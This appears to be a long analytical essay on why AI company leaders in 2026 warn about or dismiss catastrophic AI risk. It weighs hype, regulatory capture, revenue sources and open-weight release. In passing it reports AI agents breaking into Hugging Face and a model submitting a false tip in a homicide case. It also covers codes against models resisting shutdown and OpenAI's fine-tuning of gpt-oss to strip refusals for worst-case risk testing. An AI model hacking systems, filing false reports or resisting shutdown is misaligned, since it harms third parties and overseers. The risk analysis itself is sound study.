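| Amodei, Anthropic | 12 September | 3 | 4 | Most of the plan depends on rivals |
| Altman, OpenAI | By 14 September | – | 4 | His company caused the incident |
| Musk, xAI | By 14 September | – | 4 | Reportedly opposed an industry self-regulator |
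| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By 14 September | – | 4 | Relies on a brief news report |
| Pichai, Google | 29 September | – | 1? | Signed a voluntary pledge |
| Nadella, Microsoft | 13 September | 3? | 1? | Unclear whether he would accept limits |
| Suleyman, Microsoft | 14 September | 3 | 1? | "Coordinate" could mean a good deal more |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | 15 September | 1 | 1 | Shares some concern about self-improving AI |
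| Huang, Nvidia | 15 and 20 September | 0 | 0 | Calls safety concerns legitimate |
| Amazon's leaders | – | – | – | No answer to score |

The scores make the leaders' disagreement about policy look larger than it was. Altman, Zuckerberg and Huang all think a company should hold back a model it considers unsafe, but they disagree about whether to trust each company to make that decision on its own while competing with the others.

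### Which motives fit the answers

If warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, the call to slow down was a good opportunity to give one. Huang could have called the danger real and still opposed slowing down, which is roughly what one would expect if he wanted to advertise the power of his chips. Instead, he said on television that the danger was imaginary. This is hard to reconcile with the advertising version of the hype hypothesis, which already looked weak.

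Brand differentiation isn't a much better explanation. A rival's agents had just hacked another company, and Amodei could have told business customers at Dreamforce that Anthropic was the safe choice. Instead, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, he said that it was tempting to attack a competitor but that companies should examine their own records, and he was sure Anthropic's wasn't perfect. His essay also mentions similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Humility can be a selling point too, and Amodei's label for the episode, "OAI-HF", keeps OpenAI's initials attached to it. Still, a company that wanted to be the only careful one would be unlikely to ask governments to require the same care from its rivals.

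The regulatory capture version of the hype hypothesis fits better, because the market leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wanted to slow down and Meta, which was trying to catch up, did not. A coordinated slowdown tends to preserve each company's position relative to its competitors, and Amodei recommends it as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Musk's response fits less well, because he agreed even though xAI was also behind the leaders.

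But an honest person caught in a race would write the same sentence, since nobody wants to be worse off for signing an agreement. Capture and sincerity both predict support for a joint slowdown. They make different predictions about steps Anthropic has to take alone, such as letting in outside evaluators who might embarrass it. Amodei wrote in a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that embedded evaluators had started work at the company. That supports sincerity a little, although the evaluators' value depends on what they are allowed to publish.

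The timing is a problem for the investor version of the hype hypothesis. Anthropic filed for its share sale in October, and investors who expect rapid growth don't usually want to hear that the company plans to slow down. Amodei seems to have been aware of this. He told the Dreamforce audience that businesses were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value they could get from AI even if it stopped improving. That message was reassuring for customers and shareholders, and it may be true.

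### The lunch and the pledge

Companies risked little by agreeing to a slowdown as long as one was unlikely. President Donald Trump had already rejected calls for more regulation, and AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names Huang among his advisers on AI. Anyone who dismissed the danger therefore had the president's sympathy, so there was a motive for dismissing it as well as motives for warning about it.

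On 29 September Trump hosted the industry's leaders for lunch at the White House, and six of them signed a one-page accord: Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They promised that each company would have internal safety controls, an independent auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, points out that it contains no penalties and no timetable.

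The accord was largely Zuckerberg's work. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang, who helped gather support, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Two weeks earlier, he had written that each lab should look after its own safety, and he persuaded his rivals to sign a promise to do roughly that. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism.

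The signatures, like those on the 2023 extinction statement, are poor evidence of what the signers believe. Huang signed a couple of weeks after saying he wanted no new laws, though the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei also signed, while telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was still under discussion. In November he praised the accord for advocating steps similar to his own. That overstates the similarity, because the accord's auditors would check a company's controls with much less access than the evaluators he proposed, who would work inside the company.

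In private at the lunch, after the executives had agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) relays this from The Wall Street Journal, whose sources were people familiar with the matter. Those people may have had their own reasons for talking, and a dishonest person would have given the same answer as Amodei. The questioning is better evidence than his reply, because if his warnings were good advertising for the industry, its other leaders would have had little reason to question him about them, least of all Huang, whose company supplies the chips.

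According to second-hand accounts of Wall Street Journal reporting, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a proposed body through which the industry would regulate itself, while Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk opposed it. If the accounts are right, Musk publicly agreed that companies should slow down but opposed a body that might have helped them do it. He could have had good reasons, such as distrusting a body run by his competitors. Even so, a 4 based on a quick expression of support deserves less weight than one based on action that required a sacrifice.

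Anthropic kept asking for more than the accord contains. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier more generally. He still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His policy score stays at 4.

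### What moved Microsoft

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Nadella was at the lunch. Microsoft may have found the text too weak or too strong, or its lawyers may have wanted more time, so the missing signature is weak evidence of the company's views. The statements its leaders made before and afterwards are better evidence.

The Hugging Face break-in may help explain Microsoft's change of tone, but it can't be why the company started writing its draft code of conduct. The draft had been in development for five to six months when Suleyman published it, according to Duprey, so work must have begun around March or April, well before the break-in. Suleyman named the incident as his reason for speaking, and Nadella had discussed it on an earnings call on 29 July. It may have affected when Microsoft published the code and how Suleyman presented it.

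The code would require Microsoft's models never to resist correction or shutdown and to communicate in ways that humans can understand. Microsoft invited public comment for six weeks before using the code to train future models. The code also states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood for models. By contrast, people at Anthropic say they are deeply uncertain whether Claude has moral status. A company can hold views like Microsoft's sincerely and also benefit from the contrast with a competitor.

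Product strategy explains Nadella's statements rather well. When he brought up the break-in in July, he concluded that customers should keep their data and memory separate from any particular model, so that each model is "swappable". Microsoft's Foundry platform offers more than 11,000 models, and its Agent 365 service had nearly 40 million registered agents two months after launch. In September he argued for both human control and more control for businesses.

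In October, Nadella wrote on X that companies should treat powerful models as potential insider threats. "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," he wrote. He compared the necessary safeguard to an emergency brake that lets an authorised person stop a model mid-task. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) reported that he also told companies not to rely on assurances from AI model makers. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then disclosed further incidents, including one in which an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a police homicide case, so his advice was sensible. Following it would also lead many companies to buy from Microsoft.

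Nadella's emergency brake is hard to score. He accepts that a model might act against its users' wishes, which suggests a 3, but he seems to have in mind damage to a business. A strict scorer would not count that as a catastrophe and would give him a 1. The same doubt applies to his September remarks, though his use of "superintelligence" suggests he may have meant a larger danger.

Public opinion may have mattered as well. In June, a month before the break-in, Nadella was already worrying about whether society would let a few models absorb everyone else's business. Microsoft spent about $116 billion on capital projects in its last financial year, and people across the United States were protesting against new data centres. This gave the company good reason to sound as though it shared the public's concerns.

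Neither public opinion nor the break-in can explain Microsoft's move by itself, because Zuckerberg and Huang faced the same public and read the same news, yet moved in the other direction or not at all. Something particular to Microsoft has to explain the difference, and it may be what the company sells. Amazon would be the natural company to test this against, since it also rents out computing power, but its leaders gave no clear answer.

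Another possible explanation is Suleyman, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement before joining Microsoft and was already talking about keeping superintelligence under human control in November 2025. His danger score was 3 then and is still 3. Much of the apparent change at Microsoft is Nadella moving closer to Suleyman, whom he put in charge of AI. Suleyman's call for the labs to coordinate is the part of Microsoft's position that product strategy explains least well, because Microsoft cannot sell coordination between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

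Most likely, Suleyman's views led to the code, the break-in provided the occasion, and Microsoft's products influenced what Nadella chose to warn about. Microsoft could weaken the commercial part of this explanation by supporting a rule that restricted its own models and did not help it sell anything.

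## Does business model explain who warns?

Microsoft's new interest in controlling AI fits what it sells rather well. If every company's stance on AI risk fit its business this well, we could predict who warns from companies' financial accounts, and executives' beliefs would hardly matter. We can also use the accounts to test Lovely's assumption that the companies face similar incentives.

### Where the money comes from

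Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from Claude. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure for a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, attributes 79% of revenue in the first nine months of the year to usage-based charges and 21% to subscriptions. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company's IPO prospectus contains no plan to sell advertising.

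OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same three months, about half from businesses and half from consumers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which relays American reporting. The gap between the two companies is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI has also started testing advertisements in the free and cheaper versions of ChatGPT, but that income would depend on its models too.

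Meta is at the other extreme. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives advertising revenue of $63.06 billion out of $64.60 billion in total revenue. Everything else Meta sells, including headsets and any paid AI, makes up the remaining 2.4%.

Microsoft is harder to classify because it sells so much AI made by other companies. Its cloud division brought in $39.3 billion of its $90 billion in revenue from April to June. Duprey reports that Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, has more than 30 million paid seats. If customers paid the launch price of $30 a month for every seat, Copilot would bring in about $2.7 billion a quarter, or about 3% of revenue. Much of Copilot has run on OpenAI's models, so the share of revenue that depends on Microsoft's own models must be smaller.

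The figures for Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia below come from their last full financial years and are rounded.

| Company | Revenue | Main sources | Share from selling its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | Paid access to Claude | Nearly all |
| OpenAI | $10bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | ChatGPT subscriptions and business customers | Nearly all |
| Meta | $65bn (Jul–Sep 2026) | Advertising, 98% | Under 3% |
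| Microsoft | $90bn (Apr–Jun 2026) | Cloud computing and software | Probably under 3% |
| Alphabet | $400bn (2025) | Advertising, nearly three-quarters; cloud, about 15% | Not published separately |
| Amazon | $717bn (2025) | Retail; cloud, about 18% | Not published separately, surely small |
| Nvidia | $216bn (year to January 2026) | Data-centre products, about 90% | Close to none |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | No comparable figure | Satellite internet and rocket launches | Probably small |

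SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. So xAI no longer counts as an independent AI laboratory, if it ever did.

On these figures, the companies face different incentives. A scare that halved demand for AI models would cost Anthropic about half its income but might not affect Meta's advertising income.

### Shares in each other's success

The incentives are closer than the table suggests, though, because several of the large companies profit when Anthropic or OpenAI does well.

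Amazon is the best example. It put another $5 billion into Anthropic in April and may add $20 billion more, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter, compared with an operating profit of about $80 billion for all of 2025. If Dario Amodei's warnings make Anthropic look more valuable, Amazon's leaders have had a strong financial reason to repeat them, or at least to say that he has a point, but they have hardly mentioned the subject.

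Google, another investor in Anthropic, also rents it computers. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring.

These holdings still support part of Lovely's argument. He can no longer treat Amazon as if it were in Anthropic's position, but Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic, and its silence is what we would expect if its leaders thought that talk of extinction didn't raise the value of that stake.

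### What each kind of income predicts

Income could affect what leaders say in several ways, and people who offer business model as an explanation tend to run them together.

- **Specialised developers gain when AI sounds powerful.** They sell little else, and their valuations depend on what their models might do in future. Anthropic and OpenAI should warn, as should smaller specialists such as Mistral, and they should warn most when they most need money.
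- **Diversified companies have more to lose from alarm.** A public that fears AI may turn against the search engines, social networks and office software that contain it. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon should therefore play the danger down or keep quiet.
- **Suppliers lose if development slows.** Nvidia should dismiss anything that might persuade its customers to buy fewer chips. Cloud companies should lean the same way.

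The argument about diversified companies overlooks how much more specialists could lose to regulation. Meta would keep 98% of its revenue if a regulator blocked its newest model, while Anthropic would lose nearly all of its revenue if a regulator blocked Claude. In June, during Anthropic's fight with the federal government, the analyst Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that the company was hurting itself most, including its future valuation, and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. On this view, specialists should warn the least because they have the most to lose if officials become alarmed.

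Diversified companies have experience of being sued. Meta's accounts for the third quarter include a $9.89 billion charge for settling with American states over social media and teenagers' mental health. When a company has just paid that much over harm its products allegedly did, it has an obvious reason not to volunteer that its next product might be worse. That seems to me a better explanation for Meta's caution than the size of its other businesses.

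### Testing the predictions on pairs

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most similar incomes in the table, but their chief executives sounded very different in 2026. Amodei scored a 4 before September and Altman scored a 1, though Altman's score is uncertain. OpenAI also needed investors more. It had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, against $567 million at Anthropic, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If warnings attract investors, Altman should have warned more than Amodei did.

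Different customers could plausibly explain the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but that explanation rests on brand differentiation rather than dependence on AI. OpenAI sells to a mass audience that wants a helpful assistant, while Anthropic relies more on companies, which might pay extra for a supplier that worries about risk. Sacra describes trust as Anthropic's point of difference and mentions a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of advertisements. The customer explanation also fits poorly with 2023, when Altman signed the extinction statement even though OpenAI already had a huge consumer product.

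Mistral is an even worse fit. It is a specialised developer that has to raise money from outsiders, yet its leaders dismiss the danger. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, which may explain their view better than how it earns its money.

Microsoft and OpenAI are a useful comparison because their financial interests overlapped for years. Microsoft owned a large stake, sold OpenAI's models through its cloud and built Copilot on them. Anything that made those models sound more powerful should have helped Microsoft, yet Nadella said he was "not at all worried" and later mocked claims about AGI. This isn't decisive, because Microsoft could have left the warnings to OpenAI and still benefited from them. But if the warnings helped sell the models, it is hard to see why Nadella would contradict them instead of staying quiet.

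The timing of Microsoft's later change fits the business-model explanation better. Until October 2025, its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing AGI by itself. A new agreement removed the restriction, and within about two weeks Suleyman had announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft therefore began talking about keeping superintelligence under control at almost the same time as it began trying to build it. It may have been promoting a new product, but it is equally possible that people think harder about a danger once they are responsible for it, and the timing is consistent with both explanations.

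Google and Meta both depend on advertising, so if business model explained who warns, their leaders should sound alike. Sundar Pichai sounds roughly as this explanation predicts, but Demis Hassabis doesn't, although both work for the same shareholders. Perhaps the head of a laboratory can speak more freely than the head of its parent company. Musk is harder to explain this way, since he runs all of SpaceX and has warned of extinction for years.

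Some of this may depend on whether a company's leader is a founder, which the revenue table leaves out. Pichai, Nadella and Andy Jassy are hired managers, and they mostly scored a 1 or had too little on record to score before September. Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang each helped to found the company they run or a part of it, and their scores range from 0 to 4. Founders can be harder to remove. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a company organised by its founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and an independent trust elects most of the directors, so investors who dislike Amodei's warnings can do little about them. Such control would explain why a founder speaks bluntly, but not whether he warns of catastrophe or dismisses it.

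The supplier explanation fits Nvidia. About nine-tenths of its revenue depends on other companies building data centres, and Huang has rejected both the danger and the slowdown more firmly than anyone else on the list. The explanation doesn't fit Google, because Hassabis backed the slowdown even though the company's cloud business stands to collect $121.3 billion from Anthropic. Nvidia depends far more on supplying other companies than Google does, so perhaps this motive affects what executives say only when it is this strong.

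### Which companies it gets wrong

Someone using only the revenue table would have predicted most of the record before September 2026. The prediction is right about Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, but wrong about xAI. At Google, it is right about Pichai and wrong about Hassabis. For OpenAI, it fits the company's documents and Altman's 2023 statements much better than what he emphasised in 2026.

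Business model is right about five of the eight companies and half right about two more, which is only slightly better than guessing that no company will warn. That guess is right about Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, and half right about Google. A company's silence needs little explanation, because most executives in most industries don't tell the public that their products might kill everyone. Business model improves on the guess only for Anthropic and, in part, OpenAI, the two companies whose warnings inspired the explanation.

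The business-model explanation fit events less well in September. Microsoft moved towards warning while still earning nearly all its money from cloud computing and software, and Altman and Amodei endorsed a slowdown that could have delayed their main source of income. I suspect business model affects how much a company's leaders say and which dangers they mention more than it affects whether they think catastrophe is possible. Nadella's preference for swappable models is a good example of its effect on what leaders say.

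### Leaders and followers

A company's position in the race is separate from its source of income. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leaders here because their models have been the strongest, while xAI and Meta are followers. Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", and released it in the third quarter, long after the leaders had frontier models of their own. If warnings serve regulatory capture, leaders should support costly rules and followers should oppose them.

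California has provided two tests. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and gives some protection to employees who raise concerns.

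| Company | Place in the race | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader | Opposed | Did not endorse; wanted compliance with federal or European rules to suffice |
| Google | Leader | Opposed | Did not endorse |
| Anthropic | Leader in models, much smaller in revenue | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed |
| Meta | Follower | Opposed | Did not endorse; welcomed it after the signing |
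| xAI | Follower | Musk supported it | No prominent position |

Companies' positions on SB 1047 fit the capture explanation poorly. Two leading companies opposed the bill, though they could easily have afforded to comply, and a trailing competitor supported it. OpenAI's opposition is the strongest evidence against capture, because Altman had asked the Senate for federal licensing only a year earlier and critics had treated that request as the textbook case of it.

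OpenAI's opposition to the state bill could still fit the regulatory capture explanation. A company seeking capture wants rules it can shape, and OpenAI argued that safety rules should come from Washington, where it had more influence than it did over a state senator's bill. Liability for catastrophes is also expensive, even for a market leader. But by 2025 Altman was arguing against federal approval too, so the capture explanation needs an example of a rule OpenAI was trying to get during those two years.

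### Two readings of Anthropic

Anthropic is the company for which the charge of capture is most plausible, and its record supports more than one reading.

A suspicious reader could argue that Anthropic has favored stricter rules as it has gotten further ahead, as the capture version predicts. Anthropic first said it would support SB 1047 only with changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After legislators softened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it. Anthropic then fully supported SB 53, which mostly required things it was already doing. In 2026, the year its quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's, it asked for much more, first for government power to block models and later for limits on speed.

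On the more charitable reading, Anthropic's proposed rules would give it little advantage over competitors. They exempt small companies, which the fixed costs of compliance hurt most, and the expense of a few hundred safety staff would be small for Google or Meta. In 2024, Anthropic was one of the smaller companies that SB 1047 would have covered, yet it was more favourable to the bill than its larger rivals. Its demands also grew as models became much more capable, which is the reason Amodei gives for the change.

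Limits on speed, by contrast, could hurt a rich rival, but they could also hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus and found that its business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning that AI takes over improving AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Amodei's proposed law would restrict the use of AI to improve AI.

I lean towards the charitable reading of 2024 and am less sure about 2026. I would think regulatory capture more likely if Anthropic supported a rule that exempts its own way of working, or dropped its demands after Meta or xAI took the lead.

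### What the companies pay for

Political donations cost money, so they should be harder to fake than statements. Most of the money has gone to groups that want lighter rules. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman helped found, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up its own political committees and by February 2026 was preparing to spend about $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

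The capture version predicts that leaders will spend money to support regulation and followers will spend it to keep regulation light. Meta, a follower, and Anthropic, a leader, both fit this prediction. OpenAI is also a leader, but its president, Brockman, has funded the followers' side with his own money, not OpenAI's. A simpler description would be that nearly everyone with a large investment in AI pays to keep regulation light, and Anthropic is the exception.

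However, Anthropic's $20 million donation is not much of a sacrifice. The company's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, so the donation equaled about nine hours of revenue. That is too little to prove sincerity, but it is also rather little for a company whose strategy supposedly depends on capturing the government.

### Would a slowdown suit xAI?

*五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, sets out an obvious commercial explanation for Musk's support for Amodei in September. xAI is behind, so it gains if the leaders slow down. When Musk endorsed a slowdown, xAI had just finished the first stage of training Grok 4.8 and was starting the next, so he hadn't slowed his own company. He then proposed that leading companies test each other's models before release, which would give xAI a say over its rivals' launches and might keep the government out.

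A slowdown could help either followers or leaders, depending on how it works. If companies agree to cap the capability of their best models, followers such as xAI benefit because they can keep improving until they reach the cap. If every company has to slow its own progress, the ranking stays roughly the same, which benefits the leaders. Amodei's proposal allows either version, so Musk and Amodei could both have been acting from self-interest only if they expected different ones.

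The same article reports an event that fits badly with its theory. In May, President Trump was about to sign an order requiring a 90-day government safety review of frontier models, but he cancelled the signing after David Sacks phoned to object and Musk and Zuckerberg also applied pressure. A compulsory three-month wait for the most advanced models would seem to help a company trying to catch up. Musk may have feared that his own models would be delayed too, or simply distrusted a government review. Either way, he seems to have opposed a real delay and then endorsed a hypothetical one, which makes me doubt both the commercial explanation and the sincerity of the endorsement.

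Zuckerberg is the better test, because Meta is also behind and he rejected the slowdown. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, says Zuckerberg doesn't want anything to stop Meta from catching up, and adds that his post doubled as publicity for the Muse agent, launched a week earlier. Another commentator says Musk wants a slowdown because xAI is behind. Each account is believable on its own, but together they mean that being behind doesn't predict what a chief executive will say about slowing down, so something else must explain why Musk and Zuckerberg disagree.

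## Do open weights explain who dismisses?

Musk and Zuckerberg were both behind in September, but Zuckerberg had more invested in open weights. From 2023 to 2025 Meta built its reputation in AI by giving away its Llama models, and its chief scientist was the best-known person dismissing the risk of extinction. Observers linked open weights to dismissing the risk early on. An article relayed by OODA Loop described influential people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI warning of extreme risks while making their models more closed, and Meta doing the opposite.

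### How open release could lead to dismissal

The argument that publishing weights makes a company dismissive has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can retrain a model to ignore its safeguards.
2. If a model could help cause a catastrophe, publishing it is therefore a mistake that nobody can undo.
3. Anyone who grants that such models may soon exist invites governments to limit open release.
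4. A company that depends on open release would suffer from those limits, so it has a reason to deny the danger.

Companies on both sides accept that attackers could retrain open models. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models, it warned that determined attackers could do this to get past the models' refusals, and that it would have no way to revoke access. In its policy on catastrophic risks, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta tells its staff to plan for such attackers before any open release.

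European law already contains a version of the third step. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that models lose this exemption if they are classed as a systemic risk. A company can't avoid that classification just by denying the danger, because it depends largely on how much computing went into training. The company can still argue that legislators set the threshold in the wrong place, which is easier if the danger seems imaginary.

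The argument works much better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but an AI system could escape its developer's control even if it were never published. Meta's own framework puts the probability of losing control at about the same for any type of deployment, including use inside the company. If the argument were right, an open-weight developer would play down bioweapons and hacking but more readily admit that AI systems might escape control. In 2024 Zuckerberg did the reverse, taking bioweapons seriously and calling deception by AI theoretical.

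Cause and effect could also run the other way. A leader who already thinks catastrophe very unlikely will see little danger in publishing weights, and so the company publishes them. Either way, the companies that dismiss the danger will tend to be the ones that publish. The order of events can help show which explanation is right. A company's tone should change after its release policy does if its interests shape its opinions, and before if its opinions shape its releases.

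### Why a company gives models away

Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasons in a July 2024 open letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, so giving Llama away doesn't undercut its revenue. It might even raise revenue, by a standard economic argument. Economists call products that people use together complements, and when one becomes cheaper, people want more of the other. Cheap AI helps people make more pictures, videos and chatbots for Meta's apps, and Meta sells advertising next to them.

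Outside developers also improve a free model at their own expense. Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux, the free operating system. He also said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server designs, because suppliers then standardised on them.

Free models also weaken rivals by taking customers from companies that charge. Zuckerberg presented Meta's release of free models as self-defence, because Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Llama's licence was less defensive, since it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affected hardly anyone except Meta's largest rivals.

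These are good reasons to oppose limits on open release, but they don't require anyone to deny the danger. In the same letter, Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer because more people can inspect them and because large institutions with plenty of computing power can keep small bad actors in check. A company can therefore skip the fourth step and present open weights as the remedy. Meta also never had much need to deny the danger, since a ban on open release would have barely affected its advertising income.

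### What happened when Meta closed its models

Meta has changed its release policy twice since that letter, so the order of events is worth following.

In Meta's short letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight", that it would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, took this as a sign that the company might be preparing to scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg didn't say what the concerns were, so the letter scores only a 1 for danger.

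Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI group, on 8 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described it as closed and a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy. Fortune (2026) considered it even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, because only selected partners could use it outside Meta's own products. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

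So Zuckerberg expressed caution about eight months before Meta closed its models, as we would expect if opinions shape releases. But a company with commercial reasons for closing its models might also express caution first, so that it could give a more respectable reason publicly. Meta had just begun spending billions on researchers and may not have wanted to share their work with competitors. The letter is too vague to show which explanation is right.

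If open weights had kept Meta from acknowledging the risk of catastrophe, its tone should have changed after it closed its models in April. The tone of its official documents did change. Its new framework, announced with the safety report on Muse Spark, has a new section on loss of control, which scores a 3. But Meta had also changed its AI leadership, and California's SB 53 had started requiring large developers to publish such frameworks, so closing the models is only one of several possible causes.

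Zuckerberg's own tone hardly changed. In July, while the Muse models were still closed, he launched an advertising campaign that included the line "Call us optimists, call us dreamers," according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026).

On 10 August Meta started publishing weights again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that it released a new model, Muse Glimmer, and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. In a long essay published the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg complained that other developers' talk was "so filled with doom". But he also wrote that AI might gain enough control to put "humanity in peril", and that a self-improving system could conceivably become more powerful than everyone else combined. This is his clearest admission of the danger and deserves a 3, perhaps with a question mark. It came just when Meta's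 renewed stake in open weights should have made him more dismissive.

His proposals for dealing with the danger do suit a company that publishes weights. He argued that the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, which is roughly what Meta had been doing since April. His remedy was to give everyone superintelligence so that many systems could check each other. He also wanted fewer restrictions on the data that American open models can learn from, and defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Platformer wrote that his proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests".

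Zuckerberg even used the Hugging Face break-in to argue for openness, writing that companies handling such incidents had relied on open models to patch their systems. A month later, Amodei used the same break-in to argue for slowing down.

Zuckerberg sounded less worried about biological weapons than he had in 2024. He wrote that bad actors had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused serious trouble, and that if harmful examples began to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta can't adjust a model that thousands of people have already downloaded the way it can adjust one on its own computers. Zuckerberg's passage fits the four-step argument better than anything else he has written, because misuse is the danger that open release makes worse.

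Some of Meta's Muse models are now open and others are closed. Meta released its strongest, Muse Wonder, on 12 October through its own paid services (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Fried reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) that the company wouldn't say whether it would ever publish the weights, though its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said "We're still committed to open source."

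Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop Apple computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Because Meta can't monitor what people do with a model they run themselves, it gave the model extra safety training. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it is probably a modified Muse Spark 1.2, a model that Meta had already surpassed twice. The licence requires companies that take in more than $20 million a month to make a separate deal with Meta. Lambert says other publishers of open models also require such deals so that they can share in the revenue from hosting.

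Meta's reversal is a limited test of whether open weights explain dismissal. The fully closed period lasted only four months, and Meta had said from the start that it hoped to publish again, so it still had some interest in open release. Still, the timing counts against a simple version of the explanation, because Zuckerberg stayed cheerful while the models were closed and said most about losing control when Meta reopened some of them.

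### Companies that warn and still publish

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers tried to find out how much harm an attacker could do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how they retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They gave it web access for the biology training and had it practice breaking into systems for the hacking training. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold.

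In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had long understood that publishing weights was irresponsible and had now "caved" to pressure. Three months after the release, though, OpenAI was still calling the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". These positions were compatible because OpenAI was defending the release of one particular model, not open release in general. OpenAI also had little at stake in open weights, since its best models remained private. Its case therefore shows that a company can publish weights and still warn of catastrophe, but not that a company dependent on open weights would be just as willing to warn.

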